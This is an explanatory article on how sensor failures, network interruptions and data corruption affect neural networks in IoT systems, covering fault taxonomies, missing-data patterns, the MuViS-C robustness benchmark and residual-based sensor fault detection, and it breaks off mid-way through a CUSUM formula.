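# Reliability of neural networks in IoT systems: sensor failure, network interruption and data corruption

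## How an IoT system reaches a decision, and how it fails

The Internet of Things (IoT) consists of physical objects that carry sensors and connect to a network, such as thermostats, road detectors, river gauges and glucose monitors. An IoT system combines these devices with software that uses their readings to make or inform decisions. In many systems, this software includes a neural network, a program that has learned from past examples to turn readings into a forecast, a diagnosis or a dose. A neural network that performs well on complete and correct readings may perform badly in use, because batteries run flat, radio links drop out, servers stop for maintenance and stored records pick up errors. Reliability researchers study how such faults lead to wrong decisions, how often this happens, and how engineers can prevent or limit it.

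### From a reading to an action

*Networks of 'Things'* (Voas, 2016), a publication of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, reduces IoT systems to five building blocks: sensors, aggregators (software that condenses many readings into a few), communication links, outside services such as databases and clouds, and decision triggers (conditions that start an action). For example, a sensor in a greenhouse measures 4 °C at 02:00 on a winter night. A radio link carries the reading to a gateway, a small on-site computer that collects readings from many sensors and passes them on to a cloud database. At 02:05 a neural network takes the last day's readings from the database and forecasts the temperature at 04:00. A rule switches the heater on if the forecast is below 5 °C. Each sensor's stream of readings is one input, or channel, of the neural network.

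Any of these steps can go wrong, and the effects often appear at a different step. The sensor may return no data, or data that are partly or wholly flawed. It may work only intermittently, or slowly lose its calibration. *IoTRepair* (2020), a paper on faulty smart-home devices, describes a temperature sensor stuck at a low value, which causes a home-automation app to turn on the heater whatever the real temperature. The app in this example follows a simple rule, so this kind of failure can occur without a neural network.

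The radio link may lose or delay the reading. The gateway receives no data if either the sensor or the link fails, so Voas points out that a failing link can make healthy sensors look broken. An operator may then replace a part that works. In one of Voas's hypothetical scenarios, conference attendees' phones overload the Wi-Fi that a building's light and temperature sensors share, and readings stop arriving on schedule.

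Averaging at the gateway can hide a sensor fault. If four sensors in a greenhouse read 20 °C and a broken one reads 40 °C, the average is 24 °C, which looks like a normal reading for a warm day. The gateway's software can also fail. In another of Voas's scenarios, a blackout creates a condition that the programmers did not foresee, and the software divides by zero and keeps crashing until the power returns.

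The database may be unreachable, or it may return data that differs from what the gateway wrote. Engineers use the term "silent data corruption" for undetected changes like this in storage, transfer or computation. *Robust AI*, a chapter of an online textbook on machine learning systems, describes a case in Facebook's data-processing infrastructure that affected ordinary software rather than a neural network. A fault occasionally gave a file size of zero for valid files, which caused decompression to fail and left entries missing from the output database.

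The decision trigger can be wrong too. If a programmer writes "open the garage door above 100" but meant "above 10", the door stays shut for every reading from 11 to 100. Mistakes like this are hard to find by testing when the action is rare, as it is in many warning systems. Voas imagines a system that should respond in only 10 of a million cases. A program that never responds is right 99.999% of the time and will almost certainly pass a handful of random tests.

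Finally, the action changes what the sensors measure next. When a heater warms the air, a working sensor registers the change. If the sensor is stuck at 4 °C, the forecast stays low and the heater stays on.

### What the neural network computes

A neural network is a chain of arithmetic steps called layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by stored weights, adds stored constants and passes the results through a simple function. In one common design, this function is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Layer k then computes gₖ = max(0, Wₖgₖ₋₁ + bₖ), where g₀ is the list of readings, Wₖ holds the weights and bₖ holds the constants. The last layer omits the max and produces the output. Training adjusts the weights and constants until the outputs fit known answers in past data.

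A trained network turns any list of numbers of the right length into an output, without checking where the numbers came from. A reading of 21 °C from a stuck sensor gives the same output as a true reading of 21 °C, and a forecast of 12.3 °C looks equally precise in both cases.

A network that chooses between classes, say "frost" and "no frost", attaches a confidence to its answer. In ReLU networks, this confidence often rises when the input is absurd. The last layer produces one score per class, and the softmax formula converts the scores into percentages. With two classes, a lead of 2 points gives the winner 88%, and a lead of 10 points gives it 99.995%. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that multiplying almost any input by a large enough number brings the confidence in some class as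 close to 100% as one likes. A ReLU network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every score is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. An input that keeps growing eventually enters a region it never leaves. From there on, each score changes linearly, the highest score's lead grows without limit, and softmax converts that lead into a confidence approaching 100%.

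The proof assumes that the classes have different weights in that outer region, which Hein and colleagues expect of practically any trained network. The same reasoning applies to a single runaway channel if one class responds to that channel more strongly than every other class does. A sensor that sends 6,000 °C instead of 6 °C can therefore raise a network's confidence in its answer. A rule that discards low-confidence answers will not catch inputs that raise confidence in this way.

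The result applies only to inputs that can grow without bound, but many sensors have a fixed range, as do the pixels of an image. As one remedy, *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class to the network that comes to dominate the original ones far from the training data. This helps only with such distant inputs, so it would not catch the sensor stuck at 21 °C, which produces an ordinary input.

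### Fault, error and failure

Everyday language uses "fault", "error" and "failure" more or less interchangeably. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004), in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, gave each word its own place in a causal chain. A fault is the cause, typically a defect in a part. An error is the incorrect state that the fault produces inside the system. A failure occurs when the service that the user receives deviates from correct service. In the greenhouse, a corroded contact is a fault, a stored value of 21 °C on a freezing night is an error, and a heater that stays off while the plants freeze is a failure. (Machine learning researchers also use "error" for the distance between a model's output and the true value, which is a different thing.)

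The chain from fault to error to failure can stop early. A fault may lie dormant for years, and an error may do no harm because the system never uses the value or because duplicate sensors outvote it. The chain also repeats at every level. A sensor that stops delivering correct readings has failed, but for the greenhouse system that contains it, the broken sensor is only a fault, and the system may still be able to keep working.

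Whether the neural network can cope with a fault depends heavily on whether anything has raised an alarm. Avižienis and colleagues separate signaled from unsignaled failures of a component. For the system that depends on the component, these are declared and silent faults. A declared fault has been recorded by the time the network makes its prediction, as with a sensor that has stopped transmitting. A silent fault produces plausible but wrong values and no alarm. *Tureis* (2026), a paper on smart homes, similarly separates "fail-stop" faults, which shut the sensor down, from "non-fail-stop" faults such as stuck values, spikes and slow drift, in which the sensor keeps sending incorrect data.

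The two distinctions do not match perfectly, because software can turn a declared fault into a silent one, or the reverse. If a gateway writes 0 whenever a temperature sensor stops reporting, it hides the fault, because 0 °C is a believable temperature. Monitoring software can expose a silent fault by flagging a sensor whose reading has not changed for six hours, but a false alarm throws away a good reading.

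A single reading can be missing, late (correct but received after the decision) or wrong (received on time but incorrect). If the 02:00 reading reaches the database at 02:20, it is missing for a forecast made at 02:05, though the next forecast can still use it. Systems often fill the gap with the last value received, which may be correct but out of date. A late reading can also become a wrong one if the database records when it arrived instead of when it was measured, because the forecast then treats an old temperature as a new one.

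### Why readings go missing

The cause of a gap in the data matters as well as its size. Statisticians still classify gaps by what their probability depends on, a scheme that goes back to *Inference and Missing Data* (Rubin, 1976). *Missing Data in Signal Processing and Machine Learning* (Hippert-Ferrer, Sportisse and colleagues, 2025) expresses this scheme with a mask M, a table with 1 for each value present and 0 for each value missing. X stands for all the values, observed or missing, and Xₒ for the observed ones.

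Data are missing completely at random when the pattern of missing readings, M, does not depend on the data values, X, so P(M | X) = P(M). The remaining readings are then representative of the full set. The usual example is a wearable device whose battery occasionally dies.

Data are missing at random when P(M | X) = P(M | Xₒ). The name is rather misleading because the gaps follow a pattern, but that pattern depends only on values the system has recorded. *Label-Guided Imputation via Forest-Based Proximities for Improved Time Series Classification* (2025) gives the example of a heart-rate channel that may have more gaps when the wearer is at rest. If the accelerometer in the same device keeps recording movement, software can estimate the missing heart rates from readings taken during other periods of rest.

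Data are missing not at random when the chance that a value is missing depends on the value itself. For example, a sensor may stop reporting above some threshold, or the quantity may leave the sensor's measuring range. Suppose a river gauge stops working above 5 metres and the true levels over five days are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 metres. The true average is 4 metres, but the average of the recorded levels is 2.5 metres. Filling the gap with that average would record 2.5 metres for a day when the river reached 10 metres.

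More data of the same kind will not solve this. *Closing the Loop* (2026), a paper on generating irregular time series, notes that under such conditions no method can identify the true distribution exactly from the observed data. According to *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR*, the remaining options are to find out more about why the values are missing, or to try several assumptions and see how much the answer changes. The gap itself can be informative, since an operator can learn something about a river from a gauge that stops reporting during a storm.

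A gap in the data does not by itself show which pattern it belongs to. *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* illustrates all three with a weighing scale that may have a flat battery, miss more readings on a soft surface than on a hard one, or miss more readings for heavy objects. Researchers who test a neural network by deleting readings at random create the first pattern, which is the easiest to handle. Good results on such a test do not show that the network would still work with a sensor that fails in extreme conditions.

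### How often everything works at once

Engineers describe how often a part is out of action with two averages. The mean time between failures is how long it runs before it breaks, and the mean time to repair is how long it then takes to restore. Singh, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Reliability on the Internet of Things with designing approach for exploratory analysis*, list both among the standard measures for IoT devices, along with availability, the share of time in which the part is ready to give correct service:

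availability = time between failures ÷ (time between failures + time to repair)

A sensor that runs for 1,000 hours between failures and takes 10 hours to repair has an availability of 1,000 ÷ 1,010, or about 99%. If a system has 200 such sensors and they fail independently, the chance that all of them work at a given moment is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. On average, two are down, and a new failure occurs roughly every five hours. The designers of a neural network that needs all 200 channels therefore have to treat missing channels as the normal condition.

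Shorter repairs greatly improve availability. Singh and colleagues describe standby spares, which can be "hot" (running and ready to take over quickly) or "cold" (switched off and slower to start). If a hot spare cut the downtime after a failure from 10 hours to 6 minutes, and never failed itself, each position would be available 99.99% of the time and all 200 would work at the same time about 98% of the time. This would require a second set of sensors.

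The calculation assumes that components fail independently and that somebody notices each fault at once. Real systems often break both assumptions. In a common-cause failure, one fault affects many components, as when a failed gateway cuts off every sensor behind it. Faults can also go unnoticed. A sensor that works correctly for 1,000 hours, drifts for 500 hours before anyone notices, and takes 10 hours to repair has an availability of 1,000 ÷ 1,510, about 66%, even though it may have transmitted almost without interruption.

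Sensors with the same availability can also have very different patterns of downtime. A sensor that drops out for 36 seconds in every hour is available about 99% of the time, and so is one that runs for six weeks and then goes dead for 10 hours. The short gaps would hardly affect a daily forecast, but losing glucose readings for 10 hours would be much more serious for someone using an insulin pump.

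### Three ways to respond

Wu's *Robust Learning Enabled Intelligence for the Internet-of-Things* identifies two main strands in research on noisy and incomplete IoT data. One repairs the input before it reaches the network. For missing readings this means imputation, which fills the gap with an estimate such as the channel's average, the last value received or a prediction from neighbouring sensors. Imputation is attractive for systems already in service because the network can stay as it is. But the network processes the estimate as if it were a measurement, and, as with the river gauge, the estimate can be badly wrong just when the reading matters most.

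The other approach is to build a model that tolerates the fault. Developers can feed the mask to the network along with the readings, so that it can distinguish a gap from a true zero. They can also use sensor dropout, which removes whole channels at random during training so that the network learns to work without them. This approach requires retraining and prepares the network mainly for the kinds of gap that the developers thought to include.

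A system can also change what it does. It may switch to a fallback mode, a simpler behaviour defined in advance, such as holding the heater at a fixed setting. It may abstain, withholding an answer that is too uncertain to act on. For inputs far from the training data, Hein and colleagues suggest turning to redundant sensors or, in medicine, asking a doctor to check the diagnosis. All of these give up some service for safety, and Avižienis and colleagues note that availability and safety can conflict. Switching off is not always safe either, because the plants can die if a greenhouse heater shuts down on a freezing night whenever its data look doubtful.

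Most of these measures work only if the system can identify the bad reading. Once it detects a fault, the software can impute a value, set a flag in the mask or enter a fallback mode. If the fault is silent, the network processes the wrong reading as if it were valid, and the outcome depends on how strongly the network relies on that channel.

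## One faulty sensor: the MuViS-C benchmark

Researchers can measure how strongly a model relies on one sensor by deliberately corrupting that sensor's readings and seeing how much worse the output becomes. Brandt, Puetz and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reliable Virtual Sensing* with ten kinds of fault and nine models, of which seven are neural networks and two are ensembles of decision trees. They injected every fault into the test data, and the models themselves worked as designed. They published the resulting benchmark, MuViS-C, in September 2026.

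The benchmark concerns virtual sensing, in which software estimates a hard-to-measure quantity from quantities that are easier to measure. Brandt, Puetz and colleagues (2026) had assembled the nine datasets earlier in the year for *MuViS*, which tested models with working sensors only. Two of the datasets cover air quality in Beijing. The model receives 24 hourly readings from nine channels, such as ozone, temperature and wind speed, and estimates the concentration of fine particles (PM2.5) or of a range that includes coarser ones (PM10). In a third dataset, the model estimates heart rate from eight seconds of wristband data: an optical pulse signal, skin conductance, temperature and acceleration in three directions. A chest-worn monitor provides the correct heart rate. The other six datasets cover the charge left in a battery, a chemical concentration in a simulated factory, the temperature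 of a car tyre, and, in three datasets, the sideways speed of racing cars.

### Ten kinds of fault

Temperatures and wind speeds have different units, so the benchmark first rescales each channel. It subtracts the channel's average and divides by its standard deviation, a measure of how much the readings vary. A rescaled reading of x = 0 is therefore average, and x = 3 is unusually high. The severity s of a fault takes 20 evenly spaced values from 0.05 to 1. In the formulas below, T is the number of readings the model receives at once, and t is a reading's position, from 0 to T − 1.

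| Fault | Value the model receives instead of x |
|---|---|
| Bias | x + 3s |
| Linear drift | x + 3s · t/(T − 1) |
| Non-linear drift | x + 3s · (t/(T − 1))² |
| Scaling | x · (1 + 2s) |
| Time-varying scaling | x · (1 + 2s · t/(T − 1)) |
| Noise | x + a random number from a normal distribution with standard deviation 3s |
| Outliers | x, plus (with probability 0.3s) a random number between −3 and 3 |
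| Hard clipping | x, cut off at −3(1 − s) and 3(1 − s) |
| Soft clipping | the same limits, but 40% of any excess remains |
| Stuck-at | 3s, whatever x is |

Suppose an air-quality station's temperature readings have a standard deviation of 10 °C, the true temperature stays at 20 °C all day, and the thermometer drifts linearly with severity 0.5. The last of the 24 readings is too high by 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 standard deviations, or 15 °C, so the model receives 35 °C. At t = 12 the error is 1.5 × 12/23 = 0.78 standard deviations, and the model receives 27.8 °C. Under non-linear drift, the reading at t = 12 would be only 24.1 °C, but the last reading would still be 35 °C.

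Drift in this benchmark builds up quickly, within one day of air-quality data or eight seconds of wristband data. A sensor that loses its calibration over several months would have a nearly constant error over such a short window, so the bias test represents it better than the drift tests do.

Each test corrupts only one channel, with one fault at one severity. For a model with nine channels, this makes 10 × 9 × 20 = 1,800 tests.

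### Three measures of robustness

For each test, the benchmark squares the model's errors, averages them and takes the square root. The result, the root mean square error, has the same unit as the quantity that the model estimates. Brandt and colleagues condense the tests into three measures:

- The mean error under corruption is the average of this error over all faults, channels and severities.
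- The relative error is the mean error under corruption divided by the clean error. A value of 1 means that faults do no harm on average.
- The crossing severity is the lowest severity at which any fault in any channel makes the model no better than a predictor that always gives the average of the training data.

On the heart-rate data, ModernTCN, a convolutional neural network, has an error of 2.4 beats per minute when the data is clean and a mean error of 5.3 under corruption. For XGBoost, a tree ensemble, the figures are 9.5 and 12.4. XGBoost has the lower relative error, 1.30 against 2.19, so choosing a model for this task by relative error alone would mean choosing the one whose mean error under corruption is more than twice as large.

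Both averages can hide a large error caused by a single fault. PatchTSMixer, a lightweight neural network, has a relative error of 1.099 on the heart-rate data, but its crossing severity is 0.05, the lowest in the test. At least one fault at that severity makes it no better than always predicting the average heart rate, which gives an error of about 23 beats per minute. With six channels, there are 1,200 tests. If one fault in one channel raised PatchTSMixer's error from 9.3 to 23 at all 20 severities, and the other 1,180 tests did not raise it, the mean error would rise by only 0.2 beats per minute, or about 2.5%.

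A stuck-at fault of severity 0.05 holds the channel slightly above its average whatever the wearer's body is doing, so the channel no longer carries any information. For this fault, low severity means only that the stuck value is believable, so a crossing at 0.05 does not necessarily mean that a tiny disturbance caused the damage.

### Accurate models and robust models

To combine datasets with different units, Brandt and colleagues divide each model's error by the best model's error on the same dataset. They then take the geometric mean over the nine datasets (the ninth root of the product of the nine ratios). A score of 1 in the table's "clean" or "under faults" column would mean that a model was the best on every dataset.

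| Model | Type | Clean error | Error under faults | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernTCN | convolutional network | 1.027 | 1.403 | 2.112 |
| xLSTM-Mixer | recurrent network | 1.222 | 1.209 | 1.529 |
| CatBoost | tree ensemble | 1.297 | 1.162 | 1.385 |
| TST | transformer network | 1.329 | 1.476 | 1.716 |
| XGBoost | tree ensemble | 1.449 | 1.202 | 1.281 |
| PatchTSMixer | mixer network | 1.889 | 1.705 | 1.395 |
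| TST with fault pretraining | transformer network | 1.601 | 1.318 | 1.272 |
| TST with sensor dropout | transformer network | 1.687 | 1.618 | 1.482 |
| TST with adversarial training | transformer network | 1.764 | 1.430 | 1.253 |

ModernTCN is the most accurate model on clean data, with the lowest error on six of the nine datasets, but it has the worst relative error. XGBoost has the best relative error of the six models without special training. Part of this gap arises because ModernTCN starts with a lower error. On the battery data, its clean error is less than 4% of the error from always predicting the average, so even a modest absolute increase multiplies it several times. But the tree ensembles also have lower errors than ModernTCN under faults, so their advantage does not come only from having higher clean errors.

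The ranking depends heavily on the dataset. Under faults, ModernTCN is the best of the nine models at estimating heart rate and the worst at estimating tyre temperature, where its mean error rises from 2.4 to 11.4 degrees. Always predicting the average tyre temperature would give an error of about 8.3 degrees. In the simulated factory, most models get worse by about 1% or less, but they were not very accurate to begin with. Even XGBoost's error without faults is 76% of the error from predicting the average.

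Stuck-at faults do the most harm, with an average relative error of 1.922 across the nine models, followed by bias at 1.809. Soft clipping does the least, at 1.073. This ranking depends partly on how the benchmark defines severity. At equal severity, linear drift shifts readings half as much as bias on average, and outliers affect at most 30% of readings. The figures therefore do not show that a typical stuck sensor in the field does more harm than a typical drifting one.

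Each model failed to beat the average predictor in at least one test. The differences in crossing severity between models were not statistically significant, so they are a poor basis for choosing a model.

### Why tree ensembles may hold up

Brandt and colleagues suggest that the way tree ensembles work makes them somewhat resistant to faults. This is a conjecture, because their experiments compare finished models and do not isolate a cause.

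A decision tree compares readings with a series of thresholds until it reaches a leaf, an endpoint that holds a fixed number. XGBoost and CatBoost add up the numbers from many such trees. If a tree's only temperature threshold is 25 °C, readings of 26 °C and 60 °C lead to the same leaf and the same number. In a network that adds 0.5 to its output for every degree, this 34 °C difference would shift the output by 17.

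*Global tree forecasters collapse at the hierarchical aggregate* (2026) reports that an input far above the training range falls into the outermost leaf of every tree, so the output stays close to the largest value the ensemble has learned. The paper treats this as a defect because the trees could not forecast totals larger than those in their training data. This ceiling limits the damage from a false extreme reading, but it also makes the model underestimate a real one.

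The ceiling cannot be the whole explanation, because most of the faults in MuViS-C stay within or near the normal range of the readings. Trees have a weakness there too, since a change from 24.9 °C to 25.1 °C can lead to a different leaf. Cui, Sudjianto and colleagues (2023) warn in *Enhancing Robustness of Gradient-Boosted Decision Trees through One-Hot Encoding and Regularization* that boosted trees can be fragile under such small changes. On the tyre data, XGBoost does no better than the average predictor under at least one fault of severity 0.05.

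Another possible reason is that trees are good at ignoring useless inputs. Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022), in *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?*, list robustness to uninformative inputs as a challenge for designers of neural networks for tabular data. A broken sensor resembles such an input, except that the model learned to rely on it while it still worked. However, *A Performance-Driven Benchmark for Feature Selection in Tabular Deep Learning* (2023) found one transformer to be roughly as robust as XGBoost when the researchers added columns of random noise.

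### Three ways to train for faults

Brandt and colleagues also trained the TST transformer in three ways intended to make it more robust. All three lowered its relative error and raised its clean error.

Sensor dropout keeps a random combination of channels for each training example, sets the others to zero (their average, after rescaling) and trains the network to give the correct answer anyway. The relative error fell from 1.716 to 1.482, but the clean error rose by 27%, so the dropout-trained network's error under faults was about 10% higher than the plain transformer's.

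This version of dropout is severe. Six channels have 63 combinations that keep at least one channel, so the network trains on all six in only about one of every 63 examples, and on average it receives about half of them. *Increasing the Robustness of Model Predictions to Missing Sensors in Earth Observation* (Mena, Arenas and Dengel, 2024), which proposed the method, reports a similar drop in performance. On one air-quality dataset, the share of variation that the model explained with every sensor present fell from 92% to 50% when all combinations were equally likely in training, and to 53% with the best fixed dropout rate. Mena and colleagues suspect that the network concentrates on incomplete inputs because it so rarely trains on complete ones.

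Milder dropout can reduce accuracy less when all sensors are working. *PULSE* (2026), a study of people carrying out everyday activities, removed each type of sensor from 30% of training examples. This improved recognition when motion-capture data or body-worn motion sensors were missing, although only the motion-capture gain was statistically significant. Accuracy with all sensors did not fall. Developers can also match the dropout to the failures they expect. During training, *HeteroWear* (2026) removes single channels, whole sensor types, and all sensors at one place on the body, as when a wearer takes off a wristband.

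Adversarial training teaches the network to give correct answers for training examples with small changes chosen to increase its error as much as possible. To create such an example, the software first shifts the readings slightly at random. It then calculates whether raising or lowering each reading would increase the network's error, and moves all readings a small step in those directions. It repeats this 7 or 20 times, keeping each reading within a set distance of its true value. The altered examples make up a quarter or half of each training batch.

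This method gave the lowest relative error of the nine models, 1.253, even though no training change exceeded 0.3 standard deviations and the test faults reach 3. It also increased the error on clean data the most, by 33%. On the heart-rate data, the relative error fell from 1.82 to 1.18, but the network became less accurate both on clean data, where the error rose from 6.9 to 13.1 beats per minute, and under faults, where the mean error rose from 12.5 to 15.4.

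The benefit of adversarial training also depends on the type of fault. In *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2026), a related benchmark with some of the same authors, adversarial training reduced the relative damage on air-quality and wind-turbine data, where noise and other wrong values did most harm. It increased the relative damage on road-traffic data, where missing and frozen readings mattered more.

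Fault pretraining teaches the network to repair readings before it learns its actual task. In *From Faults to Features*, Brandt, Puetz and colleagues (2025) corrupt parts of the training data by replacing readings with the channel's average, adding a constant offset, or adding noise. The network learns to reconstruct the original readings from both the corrupted and the intact ones. The researchers then freeze its main layers, discard the part that reconstructs readings, and train a small new output section to estimate the target quantity.

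In MuViS-C this method lowered the relative error to 1.272 and raised the clean error by 20%. Its absolute error under faults was the lowest of the three, about 11% below the plain transformer's. But it failed badly on heart rate and the simulated factory, where its average error under faults was higher than the average predictor's. One possible reason is that Brandt and colleagues kept most settings from the original work on car data instead of tuning them for each dataset. The test also favours this method somewhat, because its training includes three of the benchmark's fault types. Adversarial training was tuned using the same three.

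*From Faults to Features* also describes a test on a real car. A modified Lexus drove itself around a circular test course, and its steering controller relied on a neural network's estimate of the angle between the car's heading and its direction of travel. The researchers injected faults into one wheel-speed sensor at a time. With an ordinary network, a safety driver had to take over within seconds on the first attempt, and the car left the virtual track on the second. With the pretrained network, the car stayed on course. Faults in the forward-speed sensor made the car unstable even with pretraining.

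### When the system knows which sensor has failed

The results so far concern silent faults. Brandt and colleagues also tested a declared fault, assuming that a separate detector had already identified the faulty channel. The system then replaces the whole channel with its average, a simple form of imputation. The network trained with sensor dropout has learned to handle exactly this input, and its error was only about 3.4% above its clean error (a relative error of 1.034), compared with 72% for the plain transformer. The sensor-dropout network also had the lowest absolute error of the nine models in this test.

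The 3.4% increase is measured from a clean error that dropout has already raised by 27%. If the plain transformer's clean error is 100, it rises to 172 when one channel is replaced by its average. The dropout-trained network's error is 127 with all sensors and 131 with one replaced. On these rough averages, dropout lowers overall error only if a channel is missing more than about 40% of the time. If nine sensors fail independently and each works 99% of the time, all nine are working 91% of the time, so the plain network would do better overall. A system with room for two models could use the plain one normally and switch to the dropout-trained one when it detects a fault.

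Without a detector, dropout helps against only some faults. In MuViS-C, it reduced the transformer's error under stuck-at faults, even in absolute terms, but considerably increased it under noise. *Blackout vs. Freeze* (2026) found a similar partial benefit in robots controlled by neural networks. The researchers replaced a camera image with a black frame in 20% of training examples, then tested the robots with a camera frozen on an old image. This training raised the success rate from 2.7% to 53% when the frozen camera was the one overlooking the scene, and from 0% to 30% when it was the one on the wrist.

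### Training or architecture

MuViS-C compares architectures under ordinary training and tests the special training methods on only one of them. In June 2026, Kurosawa's *Two kinds of robustness are not the same* separated the effects of architecture and training. The networks had to detect small earthquakes, tremors recorded along a fibre-optic cable in a borehole, and faults in rotating machinery, using eight channels of data. One network, CEPHALON, has eight parallel branches and three output sections, so it can still work after losing some of them. Kurosawa trained it with and without sensor dropout, which removed each channel with a probability of 20%, and also trained three simpler networks with dropout.

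The measure is the probability that the detector gives a real event a higher score than a non-event, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With four of the eight channels set to zero, CEPHALON scored 0.741 when trained without dropout and 0.982 when trained with it. Two simple convolutional networks with the same training scored 0.986 and 0.993, so CEPHALON's more elaborate architecture brought no advantage. Architecture still made some difference, since a small transformer with the same training reached only 0.899. Dropout did not measurably lower scores on clean data, but that task was so easy that nearly every network scored close to 1, which could hide a small loss.

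When noise in all channels was nearly twice as powerful as the signal, however, CEPHALON scored 0.939 and the two convolutional networks 0.572 and 0.532, although all three had trained with dropout. With still stronger noise, leaving out dropout lowered CEPHALON's score from 0.899 to 0.603, while switching off all but one branch and one output section lowered it only to 0.853. CEPHALON therefore needed dropout to resist noise, but dropout was not enough for the simpler networks. In MuViS-C, by contrast, dropout did not help the transformer against noise at all. Kurosawa's study and MuViS-C differ in their tasks, dropout rates and number of noisy channels, so it is unclear which difference explains the conflicting results.

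### Injected and recorded faults

The averages in MuViS-C give every fault, channel and severity the same weight. A real wristband may lose its optical signal every time the wearer moves and almost never develop a scaling error, so its average error in use could be very different from the benchmark average. The benchmark's bias, drift and stuck-at faults only push readings upward or hold them above average, so it does not test sensors that read too low. Because only one channel fails at a time, the other channels can always help to correct the estimate, which they cannot do when a shared gateway or battery fails.

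Windmann and colleagues face the same problem in their forecasting benchmark, which also injects one fault at a time. They recommend using such tests to screen out fragile models, then checking the rest against faults recorded in the system where the models will run. A field study could also compare how models rank under simulated and recorded faults, to find out how well simulated faults predict performance in service.

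## Finding and replacing a faulty sensor

In MuViS-C, the network trained with sensor dropout coped well with a faulty channel once a separate detector had identified it. To identify a silent fault, the detector needs something to compare the reading with. This can be a duplicate sensor, but the other sensors already in the system often provide enough information to estimate the correct reading.

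A sensor-validation architecture published in the *IEEE Sensors Journal* in 2023 uses neural networks to guard against sensor failure. It has one network for each unreliable sensor, plus a classifier that decides whether a sensor has failed and which one. It was tested by injecting faults into three datasets.

### Estimating each reading from the others

The networks first learn from past data how the sensors' readings relate to one another. In operation, the network for sensor i receives the readings of the other sensors and estimates what sensor i should read. Like the models in MuViS-C, such a network is a virtual sensor. The difference between the actual reading and the estimate is the residual:

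rᵢ(t) = xᵢ(t) − x̂ᵢ(t)

Here xᵢ(t) is the reading of sensor i at time t, and x̂ᵢ(t) is the estimate. While everything works, the residual stays close to zero, apart from noise and errors in the network's estimates. The classifier uses the estimates to find the faulty sensor (isolation), and that sensor's estimate then replaces its reading (accommodation).

Suppose a greenhouse has three thermometers that normally agree, and each thermometer's virtual sensor averages the readings of the other two. The true temperature is 20 °C, but thermometer A reads 30 °C.

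| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 30 | 20 | 20 |
| Estimate from the other two | 20 | 25 | 25 |
| Residual | +10 | −5 | −5 |

The software identifies sensor A as faulty and passes on 20 °C instead of 30 °C. As with other forms of imputation, the forecasting network does not need to change. But the replacement value comes entirely from sensors B and C, so the network gets no new information about the air around A, and its forecast will not reflect a local change such as a window breaking next to A.

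This kind of redundancy exists only where measurements are related. Mohandas Sivakumar, Segers and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Calibration and Reference-Free Drift Detection for Multi-Modal Sensor Systems*, tested residuals on five air-monitoring devices in Brussels, each recording more than a dozen measurements. The residuals reliably revealed injected drift in temperature, humidity, ultraviolet light, carbon monoxide and the finest particles, all of which the models could reconstruct from other channels. Drift was harder to detect in visible light, air pressure and volatile organic compounds. It was easier to detect in temperature and humidity because two separate chips in each device measure them.

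Using a separate network for every sensor also becomes harder to manage as the system grows. *One Masked Model is All You Need for Sensor Fault Detection* (2024) criticises existing methods for needing many models to isolate and replace faulty sensors, and proposes one network for all the tasks. This network learns to reconstruct whichever channels the software hides from it.

### How one fault distorts the other estimates

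In the greenhouse example, the healthy thermometers B and C have residuals of −5 °C because the false reading from A enters their estimates. A rule that rejects every thermometer with a residual beyond 4 °C would therefore reject all three. Rejecting only the thermometer with the largest absolute residual correctly removes A, but this fails if A and B both read 30 °C. A and B then have residuals of +5 °C each, while C has a residual of −10 °C and is rejected even though it is the only working thermometer.

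Faulty sensors are easier to find when there are more sensors to compare. If two of five thermometers, A and B, read 10 °C too high, their residuals (each reading minus the average of the others) are +7.5 °C, and those of the three healthy thermometers are −5 °C. If the software removes A and recalculates, B's residual rises to +10 °C and the healthy thermometers' residuals shrink to about −3.3 °C. Removing B as well brings the remaining residuals to zero.

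*Tureis* uses this procedure in smart homes. A single small transformer network reconstructs each sensor's activity over five minutes. The software flags a sensor when its smoothed reconstruction error exceeds the highest error seen in 100 hours of fault-free data. From then on, the network receives a placeholder for that sensor, as it did for hidden sensors during training. The researchers injected faults into recordings from five homes with up to nine residents and scored the results with F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged sensors that are faulty) and recall (the share of faulty sensors that the method flags). With one faulty sensor, the average F1 score was 7.6% to 25.0% higher than for three earlier methods. With up to five at once, it was 17.6% and 35.4% higher than for the two methods that could handle this case. The network runs on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board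 computer, and usually locates a fault within minutes.

Removing sensors one by one works only if the first one removed is faulty, which is less likely when neighbouring sensors fail together. Tematelewo (2024), in *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems*, studied this problem in rain gauges, which can clog with dust and debris. A dust storm may block several neighbouring gauges, which then all report zero. Tematelewo simulated blockages in weather networks in Oklahoma and sub-Saharan Africa and compared four statistical methods, none of them a neural network. These methods detected scattered faults well but large clusters poorly. Two new methods, which search for a set of faults that would make the whole network's readings consistent, did better on clusters.

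A control system can also make a faulty sensor look normal and the working ones look faulty. Suppose thermometer A reads 2 °C too low and controls the heater, which is set to 20 °C. The heater warms the greenhouse until A reads 20 °C, when the true temperature is 22 °C. If each thermometer were checked separately, A would appear to be on target and B and C would appear too warm. A still has the largest residual, at −2 °C, compared with +1 °C for B and C.

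### Jumps and slow drift

Suppose the residual of a healthy thermometer rarely exceeds 2 °C, and the software raises an alarm at 3 °C. A sudden error of 5 °C triggers the alarm at the next reading. A drift of 0.1 °C per day takes 30 days to trigger it, and the forecasting network uses increasingly wrong values in the meantime. If the operators retrain the virtual sensors during that month, the networks may learn the drifted readings as normal.

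Because a drift pushes the residual in the same direction day after day, software can detect it sooner by adding up the residuals. The standard method is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM:

S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + r(t) − k)

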